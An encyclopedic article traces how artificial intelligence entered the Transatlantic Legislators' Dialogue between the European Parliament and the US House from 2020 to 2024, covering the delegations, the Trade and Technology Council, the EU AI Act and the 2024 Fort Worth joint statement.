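# Artificial intelligence in the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue, 2020–2026

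## What the Dialogue is and what its statements can do

The Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue (TLD) is the standing exchange between the European Parliament and the US House of Representatives. Members of the two chambers are meant to meet twice a year, alternately in Europe and the United States, to discuss trade, security, technology and other fields in which one side's laws affect the other. They do not pass laws together, and their meetings mostly produce a few pages of agreed text, some of which now deals with artificial intelligence.

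The European Parliament is the only EU institution that voters elect directly. Its 720 members share the power to make EU law with the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states sit. The two bodies can amend or reject proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Congressional Research Service's *The European Parliament and U.S. Interests* (2026), a briefing from the research arm of Congress, cites Parliament's say over digital rules that affect US companies as a reason for Americans to pay attention to it.

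The meetings began before they were called the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue. In January 1972, sixteen members of the House Ways and Means Committee, which handles tax and trade, met European members in Brussels. A group from the Foreign Affairs Committee followed twelve days later in Luxembourg, and a European delegation went to Washington at the end of May. Willem Schuijt, the Dutch member who had led the Washington visit, proposed two working meetings a year from then on in *parliamentary relations between the European Community and the United States of America* (Schuijt, 1972).

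The two delegations adopted the name Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue (TLD) at their 50th meeting, in January 1999. Four years earlier, the EU and the United States had promised closer parliamentary links in the New Transatlantic Agenda, a general framework for cooperation, but little had come of that promise. The delegations presented the TLD as their response. According to the Union of International Associations, the plan also included teleconferences twice a year, liaison persons in the committees and a website. The delegations have met about three times every two years since the launch, but a full year passed between the 90th meeting, in Warsaw, and the 91st, in Nicosia in June 2026.

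Each side has a co-chair. The European co-chair is the chair of Parliament's Delegation for relations with the United States, currently Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat. Benifei was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU AI Act. The American co-chair is Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. Between 2020 and 2022, the co-chairs were Radosław Sikorski, a Polish Christian Democrat, and Jim Costa, a Democrat from California.

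### A permanent delegation and an improvised one

The European participants come from the European Parliament's permanent delegation for relations with the United States. Parliament's *Numerical strength of interparliamentary delegations* (2024) gives this delegation 64 seats, more than the delegation for any other single country (the one for China has 38). The political groups nominate the members so that the delegation reflects the balance of the whole Parliament, and the members elect a chair and two vice-chairs.

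A Steering Committee ties this delegation to the committees that do the legislative work. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Congress and the European Parliament* (July 2013) gives the fullest account of it. The Steering Committee then consisted of the delegation's chair and two vice-chairs and the chairs of ten standing committees. It coordinated the TLD's activities and made sure that members from across the committees attended the meetings. Each committee had also picked a staff member as its TLD contact. According to the European Parliament's guide to delegations, committees may suggest topics before a meeting, and the delegation's chair reports back to them afterwards. A committee working on an AI law therefore has a regular way to get its questions onto the agenda.

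The House has no equivalent. The European Parliament's *A bridge between two houses* describes the American side as a bipartisan ad hoc group that forms around its two leaders and varies with the agenda. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 account found no fixed number of participants, no fixed term and no steering committee, and attendance that sometimes depended on how many colleagues the chair could persuade to attend. Congress had written the TLD's name into law in 1999 and allowed it funds, but no statute specified who should belong to the US delegation.

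In 2011 the Europeans set up working groups on financial services and transport security, and that December they brought a discussion paper on each to the TLD. The American side replied to both papers the following June, but it had still not named anyone to either group because it had no settled membership to appoint from.

A second weakness, which matters more for AI, is that the House staff who serve the TLD work for the Foreign Affairs Committee, while most of the TLD's economic and regulatory business lies outside that committee's jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service reported that many experts thought it "a real stretch" to expect people who follow Russia and Kosovo to master cloud computing and hedge funds as well. The same surely goes for machine learning. House bills on technology tend to go to committees such as Energy and Commerce or Science, whose members and staff are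 not guaranteed to be at TLD meetings.

Those observations are thirteen years old, and some details may have changed, but the basic imbalance remains. The European Parliament counted eleven of its own members and seven House members at the Warsaw meeting in June 2025. That is closer to parity than one might expect, but only the Parliament's members belonged to a standing delegation.

The Senate takes no part in the TLD. Visiting Europeans have occasionally made courtesy calls there, but as of 2013 senators had never formally joined a session, and the 2026 briefing still describes the TLD as a channel between Parliament and the House alone. A federal AI law would have to pass the Senate as well as the House, but the Senate is not party to any understanding on AI that the TLD reaches.

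### Costa's attempts to put it into law

Costa tried to fix this with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue Act* (2022), which he introduced on 7 February with Democrat Bill Keating and Republican Ann Wagner. The bill would have given the American delegation a basis in statute. Up to 24 members of Congress would meet European counterparts at least twice a year. The Speaker would appoint half of them from the House, after consulting the minority leader, with at least four from the Foreign Affairs Committee. The President pro tempore of the Senate would appoint the other half from among senators, with at least four from the Foreign Relations Committee, "unless the majority and minority leaders of the Senate determine otherwise". The delegation would also have to report to Congress on its spending.

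Rep. Jim Costa argued that a formal delegation would provide "a stronger foundation for advancing our interests abroad", and pointed to the crisis then building between Russia and Ukraine (Office of Rep. Jim Costa, *Costa Introduces Bill to Make Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue the Official Group*, 2022). His office's list of the TLD's subjects included data protection and cybersecurity but not AI.

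The bill did not get past committee. ProPublica's bill-tracker page *H.R.6624* (2022) shows eleven cosponsors, eight Democrats and three Republicans, and only one step after introduction, a same-day referral to the Foreign Affairs Committee. It was Costa's second attempt. LegiScan's *Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue Enhancement Act* (2019) records a July 2019 bill, also for a delegation of up to 24, that died in the same committee. Its sponsors ranged from the conservative Republican Mark Meadows to the liberal Democrat Zoe Lofgren, so partisan hostility probably did not stop it. Indifference seems more likely, since the Congressional Research Service had found in 2013 that few members of Congress outside the TLD shared Parliament's enthusiasm for closer ties.

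There seems to have been no later bill. Parliament addressed relations with Washington again in a recommendation of December 2023. It says on its website that "efforts are underway" to give the American side a more formal and permanent status, but names no legislation.

Even if Costa's bill had passed, it would not have changed the TLD's powers. It provided for "discussions of common problems" and gave the delegation no authority to make decisions.

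### How much a statement weighs

Unlike some interparliamentary bodies, the TLD is not based on a treaty and does not follow strict rules of procedure. The European Parliament's *Types of delegations* states that ordinary interparliamentary meetings have no rules of their own and follow only Parliament's general provisions for delegations. Parliament's guide sets out no procedure for drafting or approving a joint statement. In practice, both delegations must accept the text, because neither can outvote the other.

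The form of that acceptance has varied. Schuijt records that the two delegations "adopted" a statement at the end of their Washington meeting in 1972, and *ECR MEPs Kanko and Mularczyk*, a press release from the conservative ECR Group in Parliament, uses the same word for the Nicosia text of 2026. The statement from the 89th meeting, at Fort Worth, Texas, in November 2024, is made in the name of "the members of the European Parliament and the U.S. House of Representatives" who met there. Sophie Wilmès, a Belgian vice-chair of the delegation, published it in full on her website as *89th transatlantic legislators dialogue*.

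The Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue's *Joint Statement* (2020) appeared in August of that year, after the pandemic had replaced the usual meetings with video calls. It is also written on behalf of members of both chambers, but its seven signatories were six Europeans and Costa, so it is weak evidence of what other House members thought.

None of these texts is legally binding. An EU law needs a Commission proposal and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council. A US statute needs the approval of both chambers and normally the president's signature. The eleven Europeans at Warsaw could not commit the 720-member Parliament, and the seven Americans could not commit the 435-member House or the Senate. Parliament's rules allow an authorised delegation to represent Parliament's position, but that does not extend to making law in its name. The TLD therefore has to ask others to act, and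 the Fort Worth text repeatedly urges "our respective governments" to do so.

A joint statement can still show what wording politicians from both sides of the Atlantic, and from both American parties, were willing to agree to at a given moment. That is useful evidence about AI policy, on which the two legislatures have taken very different paths. Vague wording deserves some suspicion, since the two sides may accept the same phrase but interpret it differently.

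A co-chairs' statement carries less weight. The Office of Rep. Jim Costa's *Co-Chairs Costa, Sikorski Issue Statement following Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue meeting* (2021) covers two days of talks in Washington that July, and its "we" refers to the two leaders. They could speak for themselves without the other participants' consent. They could also record a disagreement. On pandemic travel restrictions, they wrote that "the European side" called for reciprocity and attributed no such view to the Americans. Co-chairs can also issue statements between meetings, as Costa and Sikorski did on Ukraine in 2022, ahead of a session planned for Paris in May.

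Statements by Europeans alone form a separate category, and their titles can mislead. On 9 October 2026 five European chairs, those of the US delegation and four other parliamentary bodies, issued a text that the European Parliament lists as a "Joint Statement". Benifei's statement of 4 November 2026, which called the US midterm results "a clear signal against Trump's agenda", was his own, and Moran would probably not have signed it. Individual members' comments on a joint statement, like those in the ECR Group's press release, also belong in this category.

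### The laws and the forum behind the texts

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The act takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could cause more harm. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, are legal but must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Lighter rules require telling people when they are talking to a chatbot and labeling deepfakes. Most other uses face no new requirements.

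General-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and have many uses, fitted this scheme badly, so the negotiators added separate duties for them. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for new general-purpose models in August 2025. The act interests Congress because it covers companies outside the EU that sell their systems there.

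The EU platform rules are two further laws, both from 2022. The Digital Services Act governs how online services deal with illegal content and requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to society. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the biggest technology companies, called gatekeepers in the act, may use their position against rivals and customers. Both laws cover some uses of AI, such as the algorithms that recommend posts, though neither is an AI law. Many of the companies with the strictest duties are American. The Congressional Research Service reports that members of the House and Senate have worried that EU digital rules could target US firms, and that Trump administration officials and some members of Congress have attacked the rules as censorship.

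As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a comprehensive AI law comparable to the AI Act. It has passed narrower laws. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, coordinates federal research. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them. When the TLD discusses AI regulation, the Europeans therefore have a statute to explain or defend, while the Americans mostly have bills, hearings and the sitting president's policy.

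President Joe Biden and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in June 2021 as a forum for executive officials. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai led the American side, and Commission vice-presidents Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis led the European one. The council met six times: in Pittsburgh (September 2021), near Paris (May 2022), in Maryland (December 2022), in Luleå, Sweden (May 2023), in Washington (January 2024) and in Leuven, Belgium (April 2024).

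Legislators had no seat at the TTC, although there was a precedent for giving them a role. In 2007 the Transatlantic Economic Council, an earlier ministerial forum on trade barriers, added the TLD to its advisory group. The Congressional Research Service could not establish that anyone at the White House had told the House leadership about this beforehand. In July 2021 the TLD's co-chairs welcomed the TTC and called for it to have "a significant parliamentary dimension".

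## 2020–2022: AI enters through the Trade and Technology Council

The joint statement of 24 August 2020 does not mention AI, data or online platforms. It followed online exchanges between April and July, and most of it concerns the pandemic, the recession, Russia and China. Technology comes up in the passage on China, where the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue wanted the two sides to hold each other accountable "on technology issues, in terms of market and ethics" and to coordinate export controls and investment screening to protect "sensitive technology and critical infrastructure". The phrase about ethics could refer to AI or equally to telecoms equipment, and the signatories gave no examples. They treated disinformation as something Russia and China spread.

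The European Parliament was already preparing for AI legislation. Its Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) first met in September 2020. According to the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*, the members elected Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as chair and Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish Social Democrat, as first vice-chair. Both linked the committee directly to the TLD. Kumpula-Natri was also a vice-chair of the US delegation and had signed the August statement. Tudorache had a seat on the same delegation, according to a biography in 2B Security Forum's *Dragos Tudorache* (2024). He later led Parliament's work on the AI Act with Benifei.

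The next two texts, both from the co-chairs, do not mention these links. In a Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue statement in June 2021, Costa and Sikorski praised President Biden's trip to Europe and welcomed the new TTC and a separate dialogue on competition policy for technology. They did not name any particular technology.

A month later, five MEPs, including Sikorski and Kumpula-Natri, went to Washington for the TLD's first meeting of the new Congress. In their statement, which Rep. Jim Costa's office published, the co-chairs supported joint work on technology standards that "reflect our principles and values". This was in a paragraph about the World Trade Organization and subsidies. The co-chairs did not mention AI, though they may well have had it in mind, since the Commission had proposed the AI Act three months earlier.

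### Three comments on the first TTC meeting

AI first appears by name in the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue's statement of 29 September 2021, the day the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) met in Pittsburgh. The statement consists of a short common introduction, which welcomes the meeting, and three separate quotations. Only the quotations mention AI, so each remark about it commits only the speaker.

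Sikorski named AI first, alongside information and communication technology. He argued that cooperation on both would determine how prepared the two sides were for "future challenges and threats" and whether they could "compete in the global marketplace of tomorrow". Kumpula-Natri hoped for green technology, "AI that is human-centric" and an ethical data policy. Costa, who did not mention AI, began with climate change and supply chains, then asked for "actionable steps" on making data governance more consistent and on preventing "emerging human rights threats such as surveillance".

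The three were compatible but addressed different things. Sikorski's concern was strategic, and he offered no view on how to regulate AI. Kumpula-Natri used the EU's usual phrase for AI that serves people and respects their rights, without explaining what it would require of a company. Costa's worry about surveillance could extend to AI systems that recognise faces or track behaviour, but that is an inference. The statement contains no American position on AI.

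The officials in Pittsburgh went much further that day. The *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, includes a separate annex on AI. In it, the two sides affirmed that they intended to develop "trustworthy AI" and were committed to a "human-centered approach" based on democratic values and human rights. They opposed "rights-violating systems of social scoring", which rate people's behaviour and can be used to punish them for it, and said they were concerned that authoritarian governments were testing them.

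On regulation, the EU and the United States agreed that measures should be "proportionate to the risks posed by the different uses of AI". The US government thus accepted in principle the idea behind the AI Act's risk-based approach, but it did not endorse the act. The annex records that the United States "notes" the Commission's proposal and that the EU "notes" the AI Risk Management Framework, guidelines that the US government was developing. In diplomatic language, noting something means acknowledging it without approving it. The same statement reserves each side's "regulatory autonomy", so neither had to bring its rules closer to the other's.

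The two sides made modest practical commitments. They planned to discuss tools for measuring whether an AI system is accurate and whether developers have reduced its bias, to explore AI techniques that protect privacy, and to jointly study how AI would affect jobs and wages. One of the TTC's ten working groups would handle AI standards. Another would address social scoring and unlawful surveillance and run projects on trustworthy AI. A third would cover data governance and platforms, including how algorithms amplify illegal and harmful content.

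Of the three legislators' comments, Kumpula-Natri's is the closest to the annex. Costa's two requests match the working groups on data governance and on misuse of technology quite well, and the officials connected surveillance with AI through social scoring. Sikorski's emphasis on competition is further from the annex, which concentrates on trust and rights but also mentions innovation and economic growth. None of the three addressed the risk-based principle, the part of the annex that mattered most for lawmaking.

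### The request for a parliamentary role

In July the co-chairs had requested a "significant parliamentary dimension" without specifying what they meant. It could have been anything from regular briefings to an advisory role like the one the TLD had received at the Transatlantic Economic Council in 2007. The Pittsburgh statement included none of these. In it, the two sides promised contact points and regular exchanges to "stakeholders", including businesses, labor organizations, non-profits and academics, but did not mention legislators.

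On 26 October, MEP Tudorache asked the Commission's two TTC leaders, "How could we be involved in the TTC?" Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis reassure European Parliament* (2021) reports that Social Democrats and Greens supported him. Members also wanted assurances that the joint work would not lead to a revision of EU rules. Vestager replied that the TTC was meant to coordinate approaches and would not harmonise legislation, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs welcome EU-US cooperation in the Trade and Technology Council*. She also saw no conflict between promoting innovation in AI and protecting democracy.

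Her answer about legislation weakens the case for a parliamentary seat but does not eliminate it, since legislators have less to fear from a forum that cannot change their laws. A law may require an AI system to be accurate or free of bias, and what that means in practice depends on how someone measures accuracy and bias. The TTC had just taken up those questions of measurement. Its conclusions would not bind anyone, but they could reach the bodies that write technical standards long before a parliament had looked at them.

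Legislators had no formal role in the TTC. In April 2023, Fahey, a professor of law at City, University of London, wrote in *The 'sidelining' of the European Parliament* that Parliament was "formally not part in any way" of the TTC. Fahey attributes this to the TTC's legal form. EU treaties give Parliament a right to information about international agreements and, for many of them, a power of veto. The TTC produced joint statements and working groups instead of agreements, so Parliament had no veto to use as leverage.

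Fahey also held Parliament partly responsible. Parliament followed the TTC mainly through its trade committee and invited few members of its technology committees to a session with two commissioners in December 2022, where those present seemed to have few critical questions. The complaint is fair for that session but less so for the one in October 2021, which the chairs of the internal market, industry and AI committees all joined.

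Congress was no better placed. By November 2024, after all six TTC meetings, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) found that Congress "has had no formal role in approving TTC outcomes". Congress had expressed its view in law that the State Department should provide regular updates, and Senate appropriators were still waiting for a report on the TTC from two other parts of the government. The Congressional Research Service's options for Congress included adding a parliamentary component to the TTC or using the TLD to shape it, which was more or less what Costa and Sikorski had requested more than three years earlier.

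### The AI committee goes to Washington

From 1 to 4 November 2021, Tudorache led six members of the AI committee to Washington for talks on AI, a week after asking how Parliament might take part in the TTC. The European Parliament counts direct exchanges between its committees and their American counterparts as part of the TLD in a broader sense. On that definition, this was the TLD's first visit devoted mainly to AI in these years, though it was not a numbered TLD meeting.

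Mangin's *Delegation of MEPs to Washington reiterate need for human-centric regulation* describes the people the MEPs met only as their American counterparts. Tudorache told them about "the European push for human-centric regulation for the digital domain", and the delegation looked for "areas of potential regulatory convergence". It also raised the risks of future developments in AI. The delegation was now arguing for human-centric regulation, a more definite position than anything in the September statement, where human-centric AI had been one member's hope.

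The delegation also wanted to strengthen the TTC through what Mangin calls an interparliamentary approach between the responsible committees of the European Parliament. If the description is accurate, this aim was narrower than the co-chairs' July request. It would have brought Parliament's AI, trade and industry committees together without necessarily involving Congress.

Some coordination was needed because six members of the trade committee had scheduled a Washington trip for the same four days. According to European Interest, they planned to meet White House officials, members of Congress, the US Trade Representative, companies, trade unions and think tanks, and to discuss the next steps in the TTC's trade work.

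The clearest difference concerned technical standards. After the trip, Table.Media's *AIDA chairman sees opportunities in TTC for common AI standards* (2021) reported that Tudorache regarded common AI standards as a central part of the TTC's work. The two sides, however, approached standard-setting differently. In the EU, the Commission can ask recognised standards bodies to write standards that companies then use to show that they comply with a law. In the US, industry-led private bodies write most standards, and companies usually adopt them voluntarily. The EU and the US could therefore agree on how to test a model for bias without agreeing on whether the test should be mandatory.

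The special committee was still drafting its report at the time of the visit. Such committees do not amend legislation, and the visit was not a negotiation. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was due to present a draft to the committee the following week, and a notice carried by IEU Monitoring invited journalists to question him and Tudorache about both the report and the trip. The Americans were therefore hearing from people who could still change what Parliament would recommend on AI.

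### The missing Slovenian meeting and the two meetings of 2022

The co-chairs had also agreed in July 2021 to continue their work in Slovenia that autumn, but that meeting probably never took place. No statement or announcement from it appears to exist. The meeting numbers also make it less likely. The European Parliament (2018) numbered the Sofia meeting of June 2018 as the 82nd, and the Paris meeting of May 2022 was the 84th, so there was only one numbered meeting between them. If that was the Washington meeting of July 2021, the delegations could have met in Slovenia only in an unnumbered session, which remains possible.

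The co-chairs' next texts dealt with subjects other than technology. In January 2022, Costa and Sikorski offered condolences on the death of David Sassoli, the president of the European Parliament. On 28 February, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they called for immediate sanctions in a statement published by the Office of Congressman Jim Costa.

The 84th meeting took place on 21 and 22 May 2022 in Paris and the nearby village of Bazoches-sur-Guyonne, and a bipartisan group of eight House members attended. Inside U.S. Trade's *EU, U.S. lawmakers call for 'clear message' to China* reports that the lawmakers urged their governments to enforce sanctions on Russia and to warn China against helping it. The full joint statement does not appear to be available, so it is unclear whether it mentioned AI. The lawmakers had an opportunity to discuss AI, since the TTC had held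 its second meeting just outside Paris on 16 May (US Department of Commerce, *US EU Joint Statement Trade Technology Council*, 2022).

Representative Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who chaired the Congressional AI Caucus, issued an appeal for transatlantic cooperation on AI in April 2022, ahead of the TTC meeting. He worked with the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, which published the text as *Transatlantic cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2022), without the TLD's involvement.

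The American delegation to the 85th meeting, held in Washington at the start of December 2022, was unusually large. *Costa hosts 85th EU-U.S. Inter-Parliamentary meeting of TLD* (Office of Congressman Jim Costa, 2022) names twenty House members besides Costa, three of them Republicans. McNerney is not on the list. The seven agenda items include Ukraine, Iran, inflation, supply chains and "the transatlantic trade and digital agenda", but not AI.

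Suzan DelBene, a Democrat from Washington state, led the session on trade and technology. Her account covers digital trade and "free, open, and secure cross-border data flows", which she saw as a way to strengthen both economies and counter "digital authoritarianism" of the kind practised in China. Data flows matter to AI developers, who train and run their systems across borders, but neither DelBene nor the other members quoted by Costa's office made that connection. AI may have come up in the discussions or in the joint statement, which the release links to but which, like the one from Paris, no longer seems to be available. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, too late to have influenced the agenda.

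The TTC met outside Washington on 5 December, two days after Costa's office published its account. This time, officials had results to report on their Pittsburgh commitments. USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) announces a first joint roadmap on tools for evaluating trustworthy AI and managing its risks, meant to inform policy on both sides and support cooperation in international standards bodies. The two sides also planned a shared repository of trustworthiness metrics and a pilot project to assess privacy-enhancing technologies and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) in health and medicine.

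They had also finished the study they promised in Pittsburgh on AI and the workforce, with case studies on hiring and logistics. Their experts would next explore joint AI research on subjects such as extreme weather, electricity grids and emergency response. All of this was voluntary and needed no vote in Congress or the European Parliament.

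## 2023–2024: from the AI Act negotiations to the Fort Worth statement

By the autumn of 2023, leading Europeans in the TLD wanted the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) to produce more than roadmaps and repositories. On 19 October, the day before an EU–US summit in Washington, McAllister and Sikorski (2023) asked the TTC for "tangible results" on disinformation and on "mitigating the risks involved in the development of artificial intelligence" in their *Statement on the US-EU Summit of 20 October 2023*. David McAllister, a German Christian Democrat, chaired Parliament's foreign affairs committee, and Sikorski still chaired its delegation for relations with the United States. No American signed the statement, so it is evidence only of European priorities.

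The two chairs did not explain what would count as a tangible result or mention the AI Act. They placed the risk in the development of AI, whereas the TTC's officials had written in 2021 about the risks of its different uses. The change may reflect concern about general-purpose models, which had become one of the hardest subjects in the AI Act negotiations by then, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, but one word is weak evidence for that. McAllister and Sikorski planned to assess the summit with members of Congress at the TLD's 87th meeting in early December.

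### Stockholm and the elusive 87th meeting

The 86th meeting had taken place in Stockholm on 16 and 17 June 2023, two days after Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act. The EU and US executives were also discussing AI. Agence Europe's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council, Thierry Breton stresses importance of global rules* (2023) reports that Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, stressed the need for "global rules" on AI when he met Secretary of State Blinken in Luleå, Sweden, at the end of May.

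The legislators therefore had good reason to discuss AI, but it is unclear whether they did. ISDP, a Stockholm think tank whose expert took part, lists the main topics as Ukraine, the Indo-Pacific, NATO, and trade and technology in *Jagannath Panda participated in the 86th EU-US Inter-Parliamentary Meeting* (2023). Officials from the Commission, NATO and the Swedish government also attended, according to the European Parliament's *86th EU-US Inter-Parliamentary Meeting, 16-17 June 2023, Stockholm, Sweden* (2023). In a comment afterwards, available in Vote Smart's *Costa, TLD Reaffirm US Commitment to Sweden Joining NATO*, Costa discussed threats to democracy and thanked "Co-Chairman Moran", who had taken over the American side after Republicans won the House. No joint statement seems to be available.

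Even less is known about the 87th meeting. Parliament's delegation expected it in the United States in December 2023, but no agenda, statement or report of it appears to exist online. It probably did happen, because the Fort Worth meeting of November 2024 was the 89th, which leaves two numbered meetings in the seventeen months between the Stockholm and Fort Worth meetings.

### What the trade committee heard in California

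Five members of the European Parliament's trade committee visited the San Francisco area from 30 October to 1 November 2023. Bernd Lange, a German Social Democrat, led the group, which also included Kumpula-Natri, still a vice-chair of the US delegation. The committee's report on the trip, *Απολογισμός αποστολής σε συνέχεια της μετάβασης ad hoc αντιπροσωπείας στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2023, Greek version), describes talks with Apple, Tesla, Nvidia and Mozilla, with researchers at Berkeley and Stanford, and with state senator Scott Wiener.

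President Biden signed his executive order on AI on the first day of the visit. He used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. He also told federal agencies to write guidance on testing AI and to deal with its effects on civil rights, jobs and security. Under the final AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The two sides were moving towards duties for the developers of the most advanced models at about the same time. The EU was writing its duties into law, but any later president could cancel Biden's, and President Trump did so on 20 January 2025.

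The committee discussed the order in nearly all its meetings, along with a G7 statement on AI, the AI summit that Britain was hosting that week, and the US decision to stop supporting proposed international trade rules on data flows and source code. That decision mattered for AI because rules that protect source code can make it harder for a government to inspect an AI system.

The people the members met generally accepted that non-binding codes of conduct would not make AI safe enough. This was directly relevant to the AI Act, because France, Germany and Italy proposed later in November that general-purpose models be left mainly to such codes. But the committee did not identify who had accepted the point or what binding rules they would have supported. It also described California as more responsive to European concerns than other states, so its contacts were hardly representative of American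 opinion.

The programme includes no member of the House or Senate, and the committee reported that meetings with federal and Californian politicians had been difficult to arrange. The committee's members discussed whether states should legislate on AI while Congress had not. Three months later, Wiener introduced a bill on the safety of large models. Eight of California's House Democrats asked the governor to veto it, which he did in September 2024. Some Democrats, as well as Republicans, therefore resisted duties for developers.

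### Parliament's December recommendation

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Five days later, Parliament adopted a recommendation on relations with the United States by 485 votes to 77, with 70 abstentions. According to Parliament's official summary, *EU-US relations* (2023), members wanted the EU to continue and expand its technology talks with Washington, "with the aim of taking the lead" in international standards for AI, cybersecurity and other emerging technologies. They also wanted closer coordination with the US on emerging technologies where Chinese actions threatened shared EU-US security.

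By that account, the members were asking for common standards, not urging Washington to copy the AI Act. In 2021, Tudorache had similarly regarded common standards as central to the TTC's work.

Sikorski had also tried to use the recommendation to fix the TLD's oldest problem. *7 Amendments of Radosław SIKORSKI related to 2023/2126(INI)*, on Parltrack, a website that collects Parliament's records, includes a proposal to encourage the House to "establish a standing Congressional delegation" for the TLD. Sikorski argued that this was in line with the 1999 joint statement that created the TLD and would improve the two sides' capacity for policy dialogue. Thierry Mariani, a French far-right member, opposed closer ties. According to Parltrack's *5 Amendments of Thierry MARIANI related to 2023/2126(INI)* (2023), he proposed deleting a draft sentence that favoured "an even stronger parliamentary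 dimension" between Congress and Parliament.

It is unclear whether Sikorski's amendment passed. The official summary mentions neither the TLD nor a standing delegation, but it condenses eleven pages of the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) and could easily have omitted a single request. Either way, Parliament could only encourage the House to act, and the American side still has no standing delegation. Sikorski became Poland's foreign minister on the day of the vote. Danuta Hübner, another Polish Christian Democrat, succeeded him as co-chair.

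### Brussels, April 2024

The Fort Worth statement refers to positions that the legislators had taken "in April". The April meeting almost certainly took place in Brussels. AmCham EU (2024), which represents American companies in Europe, held a dinner "in the context of" the TLD on 3 April, with Hübner and Moran among the speakers. The meeting was probably the 88th. If the 87th took place in December as planned, 88 is the only number left for April. If the 87th slipped to April, the delegations would have had to hold the 88th before November, between a European election and an American one.

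No statement from April seems to be available either. The Fort Worth statement refers to it in connection with supply chains, infrastructure protection and export controls, so it is not clear from that reference whether or how the April text addressed AI.

The events around the meeting give some idea of the conversation. The Transatlantic Policy Network's *Challenges Ahead for EU US Relations* (2024) is the programme of a conference that Hübner hosted in Parliament's library on 2 and 3 April, with Moran and Costa as speakers. Parliament had approved the AI Act three weeks earlier. The organisers, a network of politicians and businesses, wrote that the EU "favors a regulatory approach" while the United States was "making space for innovation", and asked how the two could find common ground. Their description was rather simple, given that Biden's order was then in force.

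No member of Congress was on the panel for the session on that question. Gianluca Nigro, an aide to Representative Brendan Boyle, represented the American legislative side, alongside an MEP, a Commission official and people from AT&T, Oracle and a European telecoms association. Moran was scheduled for the sessions on trade and on the challenges of the next four years. The organisers held every session off the record, so anything Moran or Costa said there about the AI Act would not have become public.

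Congressional staff were scheduled to hear an explanation of the act. *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (Lynch, 2024), filed by Costa's legislative director, includes a draft programme for 4 April with a session called "Comparing and Contrasting EU and US Approaches to AI". The speakers were to be Dan Nechita, who ran Tudorache's office, and Slavina Ancheva, an assistant to the Bulgarian MEP Eva Maydell. The Transatlantic Policy Network organised and paid for Lynch's trip, so this was not strictly TLD business. The session may still have been more useful than a formal TLD one, because aides write much of the legislation and Nechita's office had worked on the act for years.

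There is thus no good public evidence of how the American members of the TLD received the AI Act in 2023 and 2024. The mood in Congress as a whole is easier to gauge. In April 2024, another group of MEPs on a study tour in Washington asked which technology bills were likely to pass. One speaker joked that a bill had to concern China or children even to get through committee, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Tech Policy in Transition*. Soon afterwards, Biden signed two measures concerning China, one to force the sale of TikTok and another to restrict data brokers.

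### The Fort Worth text

The 89th meeting took place in Fort Worth, Texas, on 8 and 9 November 2024, three days after Trump won the presidential election. In its statement, the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue (2024) addressed AI in the first paragraph after the introduction, ahead of Ukraine and NATO. That paragraph began with supply chains, sensitive technology, export controls and economic coercion by "rival powers", and treated AI as a matter of security as much as of rights.

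The members began by committing themselves to "human-centric development and deployment of artificial intelligence across the Atlantic". Kumpula-Natri had used the term "human-centric" in 2021, speaking for herself, and now both delegations accepted it. But when Tudorache took the AI committee to Washington in November 2021, he had argued for human-centric regulation. The statement instead applied the term to development and deployment, which companies carry out, and a company can call its own work human-centric without any law requiring it. The legislators gave no definition that would determine whether a given system qualified.

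The members then said that societies should benefit from AI's "large opportunities" while human rights and democratic values "are preserved". The second aim could support strong measures, since the AI Act bans social scoring in the name of those rights. It could equally mean that courts should apply existing discrimination law to decisions made with AI. The members did not choose between these approaches or say who would be responsible for preserving the rights.

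The members were more definite in the next sentence, writing that "malign actors" could use AI to "supercharge their hostile actions, including in cyberspace". Their answer was to "invest heavily in cybersecurity" and to use AI to detect and respond to attacks faster. Legislators can influence such investment because Congress controls federal spending and Parliament shares control of the EU budget, but the members named no sum or programme. They also did not discuss whether companies should test their models before release for the ability to help attackers.

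The members also called for closer digital cooperation, "also in the framework of the Trade and Technology Council". At a stocktaking meeting in September, officials from both sides had stressed continued work on AI, according to the European Commission's *EU and US high-level officials meet to take stock of ongoing cooperation* (2024). But the Biden administration, which had helped set up the council, had ten weeks left in office.

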